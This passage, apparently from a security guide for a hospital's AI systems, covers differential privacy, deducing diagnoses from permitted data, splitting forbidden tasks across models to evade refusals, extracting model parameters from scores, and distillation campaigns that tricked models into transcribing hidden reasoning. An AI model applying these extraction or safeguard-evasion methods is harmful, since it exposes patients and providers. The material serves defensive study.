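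The enormous batches were necessary because the noise in the average gradient is σR/B. With the same σ and a batch of 500, there would be about a thousand times as much noise. The hospital has perhaps 10,000 notes for fine-tuning, so it cannot use batches as large as Google's. A batch of 500 would also put each note in one of every 20 updates, which would increase the privacy loss from each update. Small fine-tuning sets, which leak the most, are therefore also the hardest to protect with noise.

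### The cost in accuracy

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, trained without privacy | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concluded that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Comparing VaultGemma with Gemma 3 probably exaggerates how much private training reduces a model's usefulness, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older architecture and training recipe.

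The large loss on factual questions is expected. Private training limits the influence of any single record, so a model can learn a fact only when many records contain it, and it may make up rare facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) is named for this problem. If the hospital's assistant is privately trained, it should use retrieval to look up rare facts such as unusual drug interactions.

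### Private training, private answering and synthetic data

The hospital can add the noise at different points.

| Approach | Where the noise goes | Cost of further use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private training | Into the gradients | None | The model is less accurate for everyone |
| Private answering | Into each answer of an ordinary model | Some epsilon per answer | The budget runs out, and the model itself must stay secret |
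| Synthetic data | Into the training of a program that then invents records | None | Rare combinations may be missing or wrong |

Private answering suits a service that gets few questions. The research partner might ask for 20 statistics a year, and the hospital could answer each with ε = 0.05, for a total of 1 over the year. It would not suit the classifier, because at ε = 0.1 per score, a hospital that discharges 50 patients a day would reach a total of 10 in two days.

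Private training is the better choice for the classifier. The model has only 21 parameters and is trained on thousands of patients, so a modest amount of noise should reduce its accuracy only slightly. Private training would also protect patients who withdraw, because the difference between two privately trained versions contains the noise of both. Each new version uses more of the same privacy budget, so the hospital should refit the model on a schedule, perhaps every quarter, rather than after every withdrawal request.

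Synthetic records are useful when the hospital does not yet know what its partner wants to study. But if the hospital trains the generating program without noise, the program can memorise real patients and reproduce them as invented ones, so it is easy to overrate how anonymous the records are. Even with noise, the partner should ask the hospital to check any surprising finding against the real records, and the hospital should count that check against the privacy budget.

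For the assistant, keeping restricted notes out of training is still better than any of these. If the hospital has to fine-tune on notes, it should train privately and measure how much accuracy remains.

### Where the guarantee stops

Differential privacy protects one record, but a person may have many. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, and Google sampled some documents up to seven times, counting each copy separately. For k records the limit rises to kε, so at ε = 2 per sequence, a text that fills seven sequences is protected only at ε = 14. A patient with 40 notes, each protected at ε = 2, has a guarantee of ε = 80, which is meaningless. The hospital can avoid this by treating all of a patient's notes as one unit and clipping their combined gradient, but this requires more noise or less data. Keller's illness may also appear in her sister's notes, which would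 not be part of Keller's unit.

Developers disagree about how much protection a large epsilon gives. By the table above, ε = 10 allows an attacker to become practically certain. Yet Lu and colleagues found that their attacks did little better than guessing at ε = 10, on a one-billion-parameter model with a privately trained adapter. The formal limit covers the worst possible record and an attacker who may know all the others, and real attackers are weaker. But their test covers only attacks that existed in 2025, and using an adapter reduces memorisation even without private training. The hospital can fairly use a large epsilon as a practical defence, as long as it doesn't describe it to patients as a mathematical guarantee.

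The hospital can measure the practical protection itself. Before fine-tuning, it sets aside 500 notes at random, and afterwards it runs membership inference on these and on 500 notes from the training set. An AUC well above 0.5 clearly indicates leakage. The selection has to be random because, as *Beyond Data Privacy* warns, tests that use newer text as the outside records are unreliable, since the attack may only be detecting the date. The hospital can also plant a few notes about invented patients in the training set and check whether the assistant completes them. Even if both tests find no leakage, other attacks might still succeed.

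The noise added during private fine-tuning also does not remove any personal data that the original model memorised from the web. Li and colleagues found that up to 87% of the text one medical model had memorised survived further fine-tuning.

Finally, differential privacy does not hide facts about a whole group. Suppose the classifier's weights show that patients who live alone return more often. An insurer that knows Keller lives alone can then raise its estimate of her risk, even if her record was never in the data. The noise should not prevent this, because the classifier's purpose is to find such patterns. If the hospital does not want insurers to use these patterns, it has to keep the model from insurers or forbid that use by contract.

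## Limiting what callers can work out by combining answers

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one patient from a model trained on patient records. It does not protect a diagnosis that a clerk deduces from two documents she is allowed to read, or the parameters that a caller calculates from a model's scores. In both cases the caller combines permitted answers, as the questioner did with the totals of political contributions, so inference control applies too.

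### Deducing a diagnosis from permitted documents

Suppose a billing clerk may not read diagnoses, but needs the drug schedule and the clinic's address to prepare an invoice. One patient receives methadone every morning at 14 Mill Street. Doctors prescribe methadone for severe pain as well as for opioid addiction, and several clinics share the building, so neither fact settles the matter alone. If the two clues are independent once the diagnosis is fixed, Bayes' rule combines them as follows:

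odds given both clues = prior odds × L₁ × L₂.

L₁ is how many times more common such a drug schedule is among patients with an addiction than among other patients, and L₂ is the same ratio for the address. If 1% of the patients have an addiction, the prior odds are 1 to 99. If L₁ is 50 and L₂ is 40, the schedule alone raises the probability of addiction to 34%, the address alone raises it to 29%, and the two together raise it to 95%.

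The hospital's assistant makes this deduction easier because the clerk no longer needs to know what methadone is for. She can ask why the patient comes in every day. The search returns only documents she may read, and the assistant adds that fact about methadone from its general training. The answer then contains a diagnosis that isn't in any of the retrieved documents, even though every access check worked.

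Checking each answer separately cannot prevent this, because the clerk can work out the diagnosis only by combining the answers. A checker that examines only the request for the address cannot distinguish this clerk from a colleague who has never seen the schedule. It must either refuse both, which stops them from sending the invoice, or answer both, which lets this clerk work out the diagnosis.

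A checker that records what each caller has already read does better, but there are soon too many combinations to review. Thirty permitted facts about a patient form 435 pairs and more than a billion possible sets. The checker also has no record of what the clerk has learned elsewhere, such as from a colleague or from the sign outside 14 Mill Street. A refusal can itself reveal a diagnosis if the assistant declines to discuss daily visits only when the patient has an addiction, so the rule has to cover all patients.

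A more practical approach is to start from the secrets. The hospital can list the few diagnoses whose exposure would do the most harm, then train a small model to predict them from the fields that clerks can read. If the predictions are often right for patients outside the training data, a clerk could make the same deductions. The hospital can then coarsen the field that billing needs least, for example by replacing the drug's name with a tariff code for a whole class of drugs, and repeat the test. The test may still miss rare combinations of values that identify a single patient.

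### Harmful answers from harmless parts

Developers of general-purpose models have the same problem with dangerous knowledge. They train a model to refuse to write a hacking program, but a user can divide the task into questions that look like ordinary programming. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt automated this process in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). A weak model without safeguards split a forbidden task into harmless ones, a strong model that refuses harmful requests solved those, and the weak model combined the results. The pair succeeded far more often than either model alone.

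The attacker can do the splitting and assembly on their own computer, so even a complete history of every caller's questions may contain nothing harmful.

Glukhov and colleagues (2024), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, suggest measuring how much a questioner learns about a forbidden conclusion from an answer, instead of judging whether the answer looks harmful. As with a privacy budget, small amounts add up over many answers, and keeping the total low means giving honest users less informative answers too. The provider must also know in advance which conclusions to forbid, which is easier for a hospital with a short list of protected diagnoses than for the developer of a general assistant.

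### Recovering the classifier from its scores

In model extraction, the secret is the model itself. A caller who receives an exact probability p from the readmission classifier can convert it to log-odds, which are a simple sum:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀.

The caller knows p and all the inputs, so each answer gives a linear equation in the 21 unknown parameters. A caller who can choose the inputs freely can set them all to zero in the first request, which gives b. In each of the next 20 requests, the caller can set a different input to 1 and leave the rest at zero, which gives b + wⱼ. These 21 answers determine the whole model.

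For example, if the score for all zeros is 0.1192, the log-odds are −2.0, so b is −2.0. If a stay of 10 days raises the score to 0.2315, the log-odds are −1.2. The ten days added 0.8, so the weight for each day is 0.08. Rejecting impossible patients, such as one aged zero, does not help much, because a caller can solve for b and the weights with any 21 plausible patients whose equations are independent.

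The hospital's access matrix gives the research partner only rounded scores. Rounding to two decimals changes p by at most 0.005, and the resulting error in the log-odds is roughly

error in log-odds ≈ error in p / (p(1 − p)).

Near p = 0.5 this is 0.005 / 0.25 = 0.02. Near p = 0.99 it is 0.005 / 0.0099, or about 0.5, though the exact error there ranges from 0.41 too high to 0.70 too low. Rounding therefore hides much more at the extremes, but a caller can avoid them by choosing patients whose scores are near 0.5. If two such patients differ only in length of stay, by 10 days, the error in the weight is at most about 0.04 / 10 = 0.004, which is 5% of the true value of 0.08.

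The caller can remove most of the remaining error by asking more questions. Suppose one input, such as a laboratory value, can be varied in very fine steps. The caller can search for the value at which the score changes from 0.50 to 0.51. The true probability there is 0.505, so the caller gets a nearly exact equation from rounded answers. Each question halves the remaining range, so 20 questions narrow it about a millionfold. The caller then repeats the search with different settings of the other inputs. Twenty such points determine the weights relative to each other, and one point at a different boundary, such as 0.755, determines their overall scale.

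| What the caller sees | Questions needed | What the caller recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 21 | All the parameters |
| Two decimals, one question per unknown | 21 | Parameters with errors of a few per cent or more |
| Two decimals, with a search for each crossing | About 420 | All the parameters, almost exactly |
| Only "high risk" or "low risk" | About 400 | Enough to reproduce every verdict, but not the probabilities |

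A researcher allowed 500 queries a day could finish any of these before the evening. Restricting the choice of inputs would help more than the query limit. If the partner can ask only about real discharges, and the record system fills in the 20 numbers, nobody can change a laboratory value by a thousandth at a time. This slows the leak but doesn't stop it, because the partner could still fit a close copy to several thousand rounded scores. If the hospital trains the classifier with differential privacy, publishing the parameters may be simpler than keeping them secret.

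### The final layer of a language model

Zhou and colleagues note that work on older prediction services had already shown that they leak their models. The equations reach less far into a language model, whose last step multiplies a list h of d internal numbers by a matrix W that has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W · h.

The list of scores may have 50,000 entries, but they all depend on the same d numbers, where d is the width of the model, so the possible lists fill only a d-dimensional space. A caller who collects more than d lists can find d by counting how many are independent. A standard matrix factorisation of the same data gives W, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

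Carlini and colleagues did this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For less than $20, they recovered the final layers of Ada and Babbage, two older commercial OpenAI models, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but callers could bring any token into that list by raising its score. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The paper also describes a slower version that doesn't need probabilities. It searches for the score adjustment at which the model's chosen token changes, much like the search for a crossing in the classifier.

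These models are long out of date, and the final layer was only a small part of each. Operators can still learn from the example, because the damage came from callers being able to combine two features that were harmless on their own. Zhou and colleagues point out that the interface sets what a caller can observe, which may include text, token probabilities, vectors and response times. The hospital should switch off anything that no caller uses. Its access matrix already reserves the assistant's token probabilities for the model engineer.

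### Copying a model by distillation

Someone can copy much of what a large model can do without having its weights. In distillation, a developer collects answers from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to give similar ones. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, explains that adversarial distillation often violates the teacher's terms of use, and that the student's ability depends partly on how many answers the copier obtains. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that protecting the teacher's weights does not prevent this copying, because the copier does not need them.

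Distillation became a source of dispute between American and Chinese developers in 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for use in training |
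| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which would be unremarkable for a busy programmer. The prompts also looked ordinary. In one example from Anthropic, the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. The campaign became visible only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Resellers ran many of the accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

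In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) took up the accusation in a joint advisory and also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the advisory, the six firms extracted billions of tokens from American models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, and distillation is the core of their development strategy. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

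OpenAI described a different method the same month. Its reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, but OpenAI shows users only a summary. The full reasoning is passed along with the conversation in encrypted form so that the model can use it later. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to transcribe it in plain text. At the peak, on 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users, though some of the prompts may have failed.

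The service would decrypt the reasoning for the model in any conversation, and the model would repeat it to whoever asked. This is close to the confused deputy problem, since the model used its own access to the reasoning for a caller who had none. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that nobody had to break the encryption or enter a database.

### How much the copies owe to distillation

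These accounts show that somebody collected many answers, but not how much the answers improved the Chinese models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the number of exchanges a crude measure of impact. Adding a teacher's answers to a training pipeline is a research problem, and researchers have often seen the student unexpectedly get worse. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which argues for sanctions, also concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain from any one campaign.

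150,000 exchanges are a tiny amount of data compared with the trillions of tokens used in a large model's initial training, but a sizeable amount compared with the roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek reported using to fine-tune its R1 model. A small collection of good examples can matter a lot in fine-tuning, so the number of exchanges alone doesn't show whether they made much difference.

CNAS takes the opposite view from Interconnects. It argues that copiers can improve faster by using a teacher's answers at every stage of training, and that other Chinese developers can then distil from the improved models. This is plausible, but it is an argument about what could happen, not a measurement.

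The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips, and says these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. OpenAI offered no technical evidence for its claim that people working for Moonshot were behind the core of the July campaign, and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons. Both companies may well be right, since they can see account data that outsiders cannot, but outsiders have to take the attributions on trust.

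The accused firms have said little in reply. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the published story includes no answer. DeepSeek addressed an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages used to train the underlying model may have contained text generated by those models. That answer does not cover the campaigns Anthropic described in 2026. Critics also accuse the American developers of hypocrisy, because they trained their own models on internet text, often without permission. Just Security treats this as an objection that advocates of sanctions must answer.

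### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI have both concentrated their defences on the model's reasoning, which contains more than its final answer. They tested how valuable the reasoning is by training student models on either the full text or the summaries that users see. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), from a Chinese financial news site, gives Anthropic's result, and *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026), from a Japanese one, gives OpenAI's.

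| Test of the student | Teacher | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.8% | 80.4% |
| ExploitBench (exploiting known flaws) | An Astra-class OpenAI model | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro (security tasks) | An Astra-class OpenAI model | 30.6% | 38.4% |

OpenAI's figures are for students that could write up to about 520,000 tokens per task. With about 16,000 tokens, the order reversed on ExploitBench, where the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% and the one trained on the hidden reasoning scored 13.6%. The comparison also doesn't show how a student would do with no teacher, so it measures the value of the hidden reasoning, not of distillation as a whole. Someone who copies a model using only summaries still gets a fairly capable student.

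OpenAI's teacher model had done only ordinary programming and defensive security work, so a filter that looks for harmful requests would have found none in the data. Training on the teacher's full reasoning still made the student model better at attacking software than training on the summaries did, at least when the student could write at length. OpenAI concluded that skills learned from large amounts of reasoning on permitted tasks can carry over to tasks it would not permit.

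In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99%. Anthropic calls this early evidence, and the figure can include only the harvesting that the company recognises. According to Anthropic, the measures work in three ways. New accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation, and older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. Classifiers block attempts to extract the reasoning, such as requests to translate it. Accounts that keep trying get tighter limits, and since 24 September they also pay for blocked requests.

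OpenAI followed in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes a combination of model training, filters and the pursuit of coordinated accounts. The filters also inspect what the model sends to its tools, because reasoning can leak there without appearing in the answer. In tests with attacking models that adapted their approach, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier questions succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra's original defences and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The model and the defences both changed between measurements, so the figures do not show how much each contributed.

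A success rate of 0.2% would be poor protection for Anna Keller's diagnosis, since one success in 500 attempts exposes it for good. A distiller needs many successes. Collecting 100,000 pieces of reasoning would take about 185,000 attempts at a success rate of 54%, but 50 million at 0.2%, and the distiller would have to pay for those attempts and hide them. Imperfect defences are therefore much more useful for protecting a large model's abilities than for protecting a single fact.

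These controls also burden legitimate customers. Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, but a customer who sends 100,000 requests could still have nearly 100 blocked and be billed for all of them. Some developers had to rewrite their software. Anthropic also says it gave up meaningful revenue, because distillers had been paying for trillions of tokens. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate.

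With OpenAI's new models, software that shortens a long conversation by rewriting its earlier part loses the reasoning that came after the change. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes more time and money and can make the answer worse. This could conflict with good privacy practice, for example when a hospital removes a note from a conversation because the clinician has lost access to it. Removing the note is still right, even though the later reasoning is lost too, because that reasoning may have drawn on the note.

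### Restriction, perturbation and auditing

The defences for documents, the classifier and large commercial models all use three methods that were already available to designers of statistical databases. Those designers could refuse some questions (restriction), make the answers less exact (perturbation), or check the questions already asked for dangerous combinations (auditing).

| Method | Permitted documents | The readmission classifier | Commercial language models |
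|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Leave the clinic's address off the invoice | Score only real patients, and cap the total number of scores | Hide the reasoning, and verify who opens an account |
| Perturbation | Replace the drug's name with a broad tariff code | Round the probabilities | Show summaries, or alter the answers to suspected copiers |
| Auditing | Look for clerks who open unusual combinations of files | Look for inputs that change one at a time | Link accounts by payment method, timing and prompts |

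Query budgets restrict how many answers a caller can get, and how useful they are depends on how many answers it takes to copy the model. The classifier has 21 parameters, so any budget large enough for research is also large enough for extraction. The assistant has billions of parameters, and copying its abilities takes many thousands of answers, so a cap can make copying much harder. Neither model should have a daily cap, because a caller can combine answers from different days. The partner's cap should be a total for each version of a model, and the hospital should ask for a reason before raising it.

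Perturbation is harmless when users know about it. The research partner, for example, can allow for rounded probabilities in its analysis. The American advisory recommends the riskier measure of subtly altering responses to suspected distillers so that their student models learn less. It also describes copiers who check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures, so the most capable targets may notice, while a wrongly suspected customer probably would not. In a hospital, the altered answer might concern a dose, so the assistant should refuse openly if it has to withhold something. The hospital should also ask the providers of any commercial model it uses whether they alter answers in this way.

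Auditing can detect activity that no check on a single request can, but usually late. OpenAI saw the first activity on 1 July but did not fully stop the campaign until 28 July, and it could not take back what the model had transcribed by then. Anthropic now closes some accounts within two hours of an attack. Companies can also share what they find, as the advisory urges, because copiers spread their requests over several providers and can move to the least protected one.

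The hospital has fewer callers to watch, and anyone copying the classifier would leave a distinctive pattern in the log. Real patients differ from each other in many inputs at once, while an extraction script sends patients who differ in only one input, or 20 requests in a row with scores of 0.50 and 0.51. A few lines of code can raise an alert on either pattern. A careful copier could spread the requests over several weeks and hide them among real patients, so the engineer should run the alert over the partner's whole history, not just the past day.

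## Encrypting data in transit, in storage and during computation

The controls described so far limit what the service gives its callers. They don't stop an attacker who bypasses the service by tapping a cable, copying a disk or reading the memory of the machine that runs the model. Encryption prevents such an attacker from reading the data unless they also have the key. It is hardest to apply during computation, because some machine normally has to decrypt the data before the model can use it.

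### Where TLS ends

TLS protects a single connection, and a request to the assistant passes through several. At the start of each, the two programs use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key and to check the server's certificate. They then encrypt the traffic with a faster symmetric cipher, usually AES, which encrypts and decrypts with the same key. The receiving program decrypts everything and has to open a new connection if it forwards the request.

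| Connection | Where TLS ends | Who can read the text there |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's browser to an edge network, if the hospital uses one | The edge company's servers | The edge company |
| Edge network to the hospital | The gateway | The hospital's IT department |
| Hospital's application to the cloud company | Often a front end that distributes requests | The cloud company |
| Front end to the inference engine | The engine, if the company encrypts its internal traffic | The cloud company's administrators |
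| Agent to a tool | The tool's server | Whoever runs the tool |

An edge network is a set of servers that a company runs to filter out attacks on other organisations' websites and deliver those sites faster. Cloudflare's *Automatic Key Exchange* (2026) describes how the company handles its side of 45 billion connections a day to its customers' servers. Cloudflare first probes each server to learn which key-agreement methods it supports, then prefers the most secure one. A clinician's browser may therefore show a modern connection even though the connection from the edge network to the customer's server uses an older method.

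The connection between the cloud company's front end and the engine is easy to overlook because its traffic never leaves the building. RAND recommends encrypting traffic between models, interfaces and applications. The hospital can test its own network by sending a prompt with a unique phrase and searching captured traffic for it. The hospital can't capture traffic inside the cloud company, so the contract should state where TLS ends. Even a fully encrypted path reveals the timing and length of messages.

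### Stored data and the keys to them

Besides documents, the cloud company's disks hold the assistant's weights and adapters, the vectors in the retrieval index, and logs from the engine, which may include whole prompts if someone turned on debugging. Some engines also move the prefix cache from the accelerator's memory to ordinary storage to save space. An attacker can convert the numbers in this cache back into the prompt. Zhou and colleagues review a defence called KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache with reversible matrix operations with little loss of speed. The evidence for its security is empirical, so the hospital should still protect the cache as carefully as the prompts.

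Cloud services usually encrypt stored data in two layers. A program encrypts each file with its own data key K, then a key service encrypts K with a master key M:

stored file = E(K, file), stored key = E(M, K).

To open the file, a program sends the encrypted key to the key service, which checks the program's identity, decrypts K with M and returns it. M never leaves the service. The hospital can replace M without re-encrypting terabytes of files, and the key service logs which program requested which key.

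Who controls M determines who can be kept out.

| Holder of the master key | Protection | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company | Against stolen or discarded disks | The company's staff, and anyone who takes over its systems |
| The hospital, through the company's key service | The same, and the hospital can see each use and stop further ones | The company still runs the key service |
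| The hospital, on its own hardware | The company can't read stored data until the hospital releases a key | Data in the engine's memory, and an outage if the hospital's key service fails |

Disk encryption alone does not protect data from an intruder with an administrator's password, because a running system decrypts files for any program that has permission to read them. A hospital, for example, can check this by signing in as the administrator of its document database and opening a record. If the record is readable, the encryption protects only against physical theft.

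The engine needs the key to the weights only when it starts, so a request for that key at any other time should raise an alert. The hospital should also disable the key to a test index and measure how long searches continue to work, because programs often keep data keys in memory and may still use them after that key is disabled.

Separate data keys also help with deletion. If Keller's notes have their own key and the hospital destroys every copy of it, all encrypted copies of the notes become unreadable, including those on old backup tapes. Destroying the key does not affect decrypted copies or a model already trained on the notes.

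### Turning embeddings back into text

The vectors in the retrieval index, also called embeddings, need the same protection as the notes. It is tempting to treat them as anonymous because nobody can read a list of a thousand numbers. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that a trained model often can. Given a stolen vector e and access to the embedding model φ, which turns text into vectors, their method looks for the text x̂ whose own vector is most similar:

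x̂ = argmax over x of cos(φ(x), e).

Trying every possible text would take far too long, so a first model guesses the text from its vector. The program embeds the guess, and a second model corrects it using the difference between the guess's vector and the original vector. After up to 50 rounds of embedding and correction, the guess is often identical to the original text.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the method to newer commercial models. The first four rows below come from the older experiments and the last two from the newer ones.

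| Text | Embedding model | Length | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| Web passages | OpenAI ada-002 | About 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| Web passages | OpenAI ada-002 | About 81 tokens | 8.0% |
| Clinical notes | GTR-base | 32 tokens | 26.0% |
| Health-related prompts | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 60 to 80 characters | 47.4% |
| Health-related prompts | Mistral's mistral-embed | 60 to 80 characters | 31.6% |

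The attack can expose sensitive details even when it doesn't recover a text exactly. In the clinical notes, it recovered only a quarter of the texts exactly but 89% of the patients' full names, which researchers had invented and inserted into de-identified records. The 81-token reconstructions also shared most of their words with the originals.

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction. Their health-related texts were chatbot prompts, whose repetitive wording may have made them easier to recover. The clinical test that Liu and colleagues cite recovered almost nothing, so the risk depends heavily on the text and the attack. Short chunks, such as a heading that contains only a name and a diagnosis, are probably the most exposed.

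The attack doesn't require unusual resources; training it for text-embedding-3-small took about two and a half days on five graphics processors. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reviews newer methods, including Zero2Text, which only needs to query the embedding model and requires no training or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. Every attack it covers needs either access to the model or some leaked pairs. A private embedding model would therefore make an attack harder, but an intruder who copies the index may well copy the model too.

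One proposed defence multiplies all vectors by a secret number s. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by scaling each vector to length 1:

se / ‖se‖ = e / ‖e‖, for any positive s.

Adding random noise to the embeddings works better. In one test by Morris and colleagues, a small amount of noise reduced retrieval quality by about 2% and the overlap between reconstructed and original text by 87%. They tested only an attack that wasn't designed to account for the noise. The hospital can add noise as a second layer of protection, but the index should have the same keys, permissions and deletion rules as the notes. The hospital should also run the embedding model itself if it can, because an outside embedding service receives the full text of every note.

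### The December 2026 warnings

Public-key cryptography assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company, during tests of models it had not yet released, had discovered that some cryptographic methods now in use online are weaker than people believed. The flaws lie in the mathematics of these methods, so correcting a programming error will not remove them. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

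A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two older families of public-key methods in common use. Their replacement is post-quantum cryptography, a group of newer public-key methods designed to resist such attacks. The main new US standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. According to Anthropic, the newly found weaknesses don't affect these standards because they rest on different mathematics. NIST (2026), which issued the standards, also remains confident in them and urges organisations to switch their high-risk systems first.

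Security engineers disagree about which older methods are in danger. On 2 December, the NSA published guidance telling operators of national security systems to look for several kinds of algorithm, including most elliptic curves but not RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that the common 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure, because the agency already preferred the same larger curve and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits in earlier guidance. This is a good objection, since the list would look much the same without a new attack. Both recommend the same action, so the hospital doesn't have to decide who is right.

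The new standards are also open to doubt. They rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and Anthropic had published new attacks on such problems days earlier. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the company as saying the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) replies that the attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy.

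A hybrid key exchange protects against a failure on either side. The two programs agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, and derive the session key from both:

session key = H(curve secret, ML-KEM secret).

An eavesdropper has to break both methods to compute the key. The most widely available hybrid is X25519MLKEM768. Valsorda notes that the NSA now accepts it, contrary to its earlier recommendations.

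### What the hospital should change first

Key exchange is more urgent than signatures because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The NSA warns that adversaries are already doing this. A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca says that an organisation is too late if

x + y > z,

where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the change will take and z is how long the old method will last. A psychiatric note may need to stay secret for 50 years, so for patient data the inequality probably already holds. A forged signature, by contrast, can't open a conversation that ended before the forger could produce it.

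The hospital should first list the algorithms used on every connection, including those to the research partner, the backup site and each tool. It should then turn on hybrid key exchange wherever both ends support it and record which method each connection actually uses, because TLS can fall back to an older one without a visible error. Next, it should move certificates for internal systems to ML-DSA. Where ML-DSA isn't available yet, the NSA's guidance allows older methods with larger keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

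The hospital doesn't have to re-encrypt files it encrypted with AES. The inventory the NSA asks for covers key agreement, signatures and certificates. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a better attack in July, but only on a shortened version of AES that no production system uses. The hospital should still check how its key service protects data keys, since some systems use RSA or an elliptic curve to do so.

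Most of the hospital's suppliers are moving to quantum-resistant encryption. Cloudflare (2026) brought its deadline forward from 2029 to 2027. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle among eight companies that support a faster change. US federal agencies have until 2030 to change key exchange on their most important systems, until 2031 to change signatures on those systems, and until 2035 to change everything else. Old medical devices and record systems will probably be the slowest part of the hospital's change. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that readiness now depends on being able to swap algorithms rather than on trusting any one of them. The hospital should therefore buy software that lets an administrator change the algorithm in a settings file.

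### Computing inside a trusted execution environment

TLS and disk encryption leave readable data in the engine's memory, where the cloud company's administrators could copy it. A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the memory of one virtual machine and blocks access from the rest of the computer, including the host's operating system. Before sending anything confidential, the hospital checks which software is running in the virtual machine.

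1. **Measured start.** As the protected machine starts, the hardware and firmware compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of each component before running it. They add it to a running value m with the rule m ← H(m, H(component)). Any change to a component, or to the order in which components load, gives a different final value.
2. **Attestation.** The hospital's key service sends a random number. The processor returns a signed report that contains m, the random number and a public key that the protected machine has just created. The accelerator supplies a similar report about itself.
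3. **Checking.** The key service follows the signatures back to the chip makers' certificates and compares m with the value for the approved software. The random number shows that nobody is replaying an old report.
4. **Key release.** If everything matches, the key service encrypts the key to the assistant's weights with the public key from the report. Only the protected machine can decrypt it.
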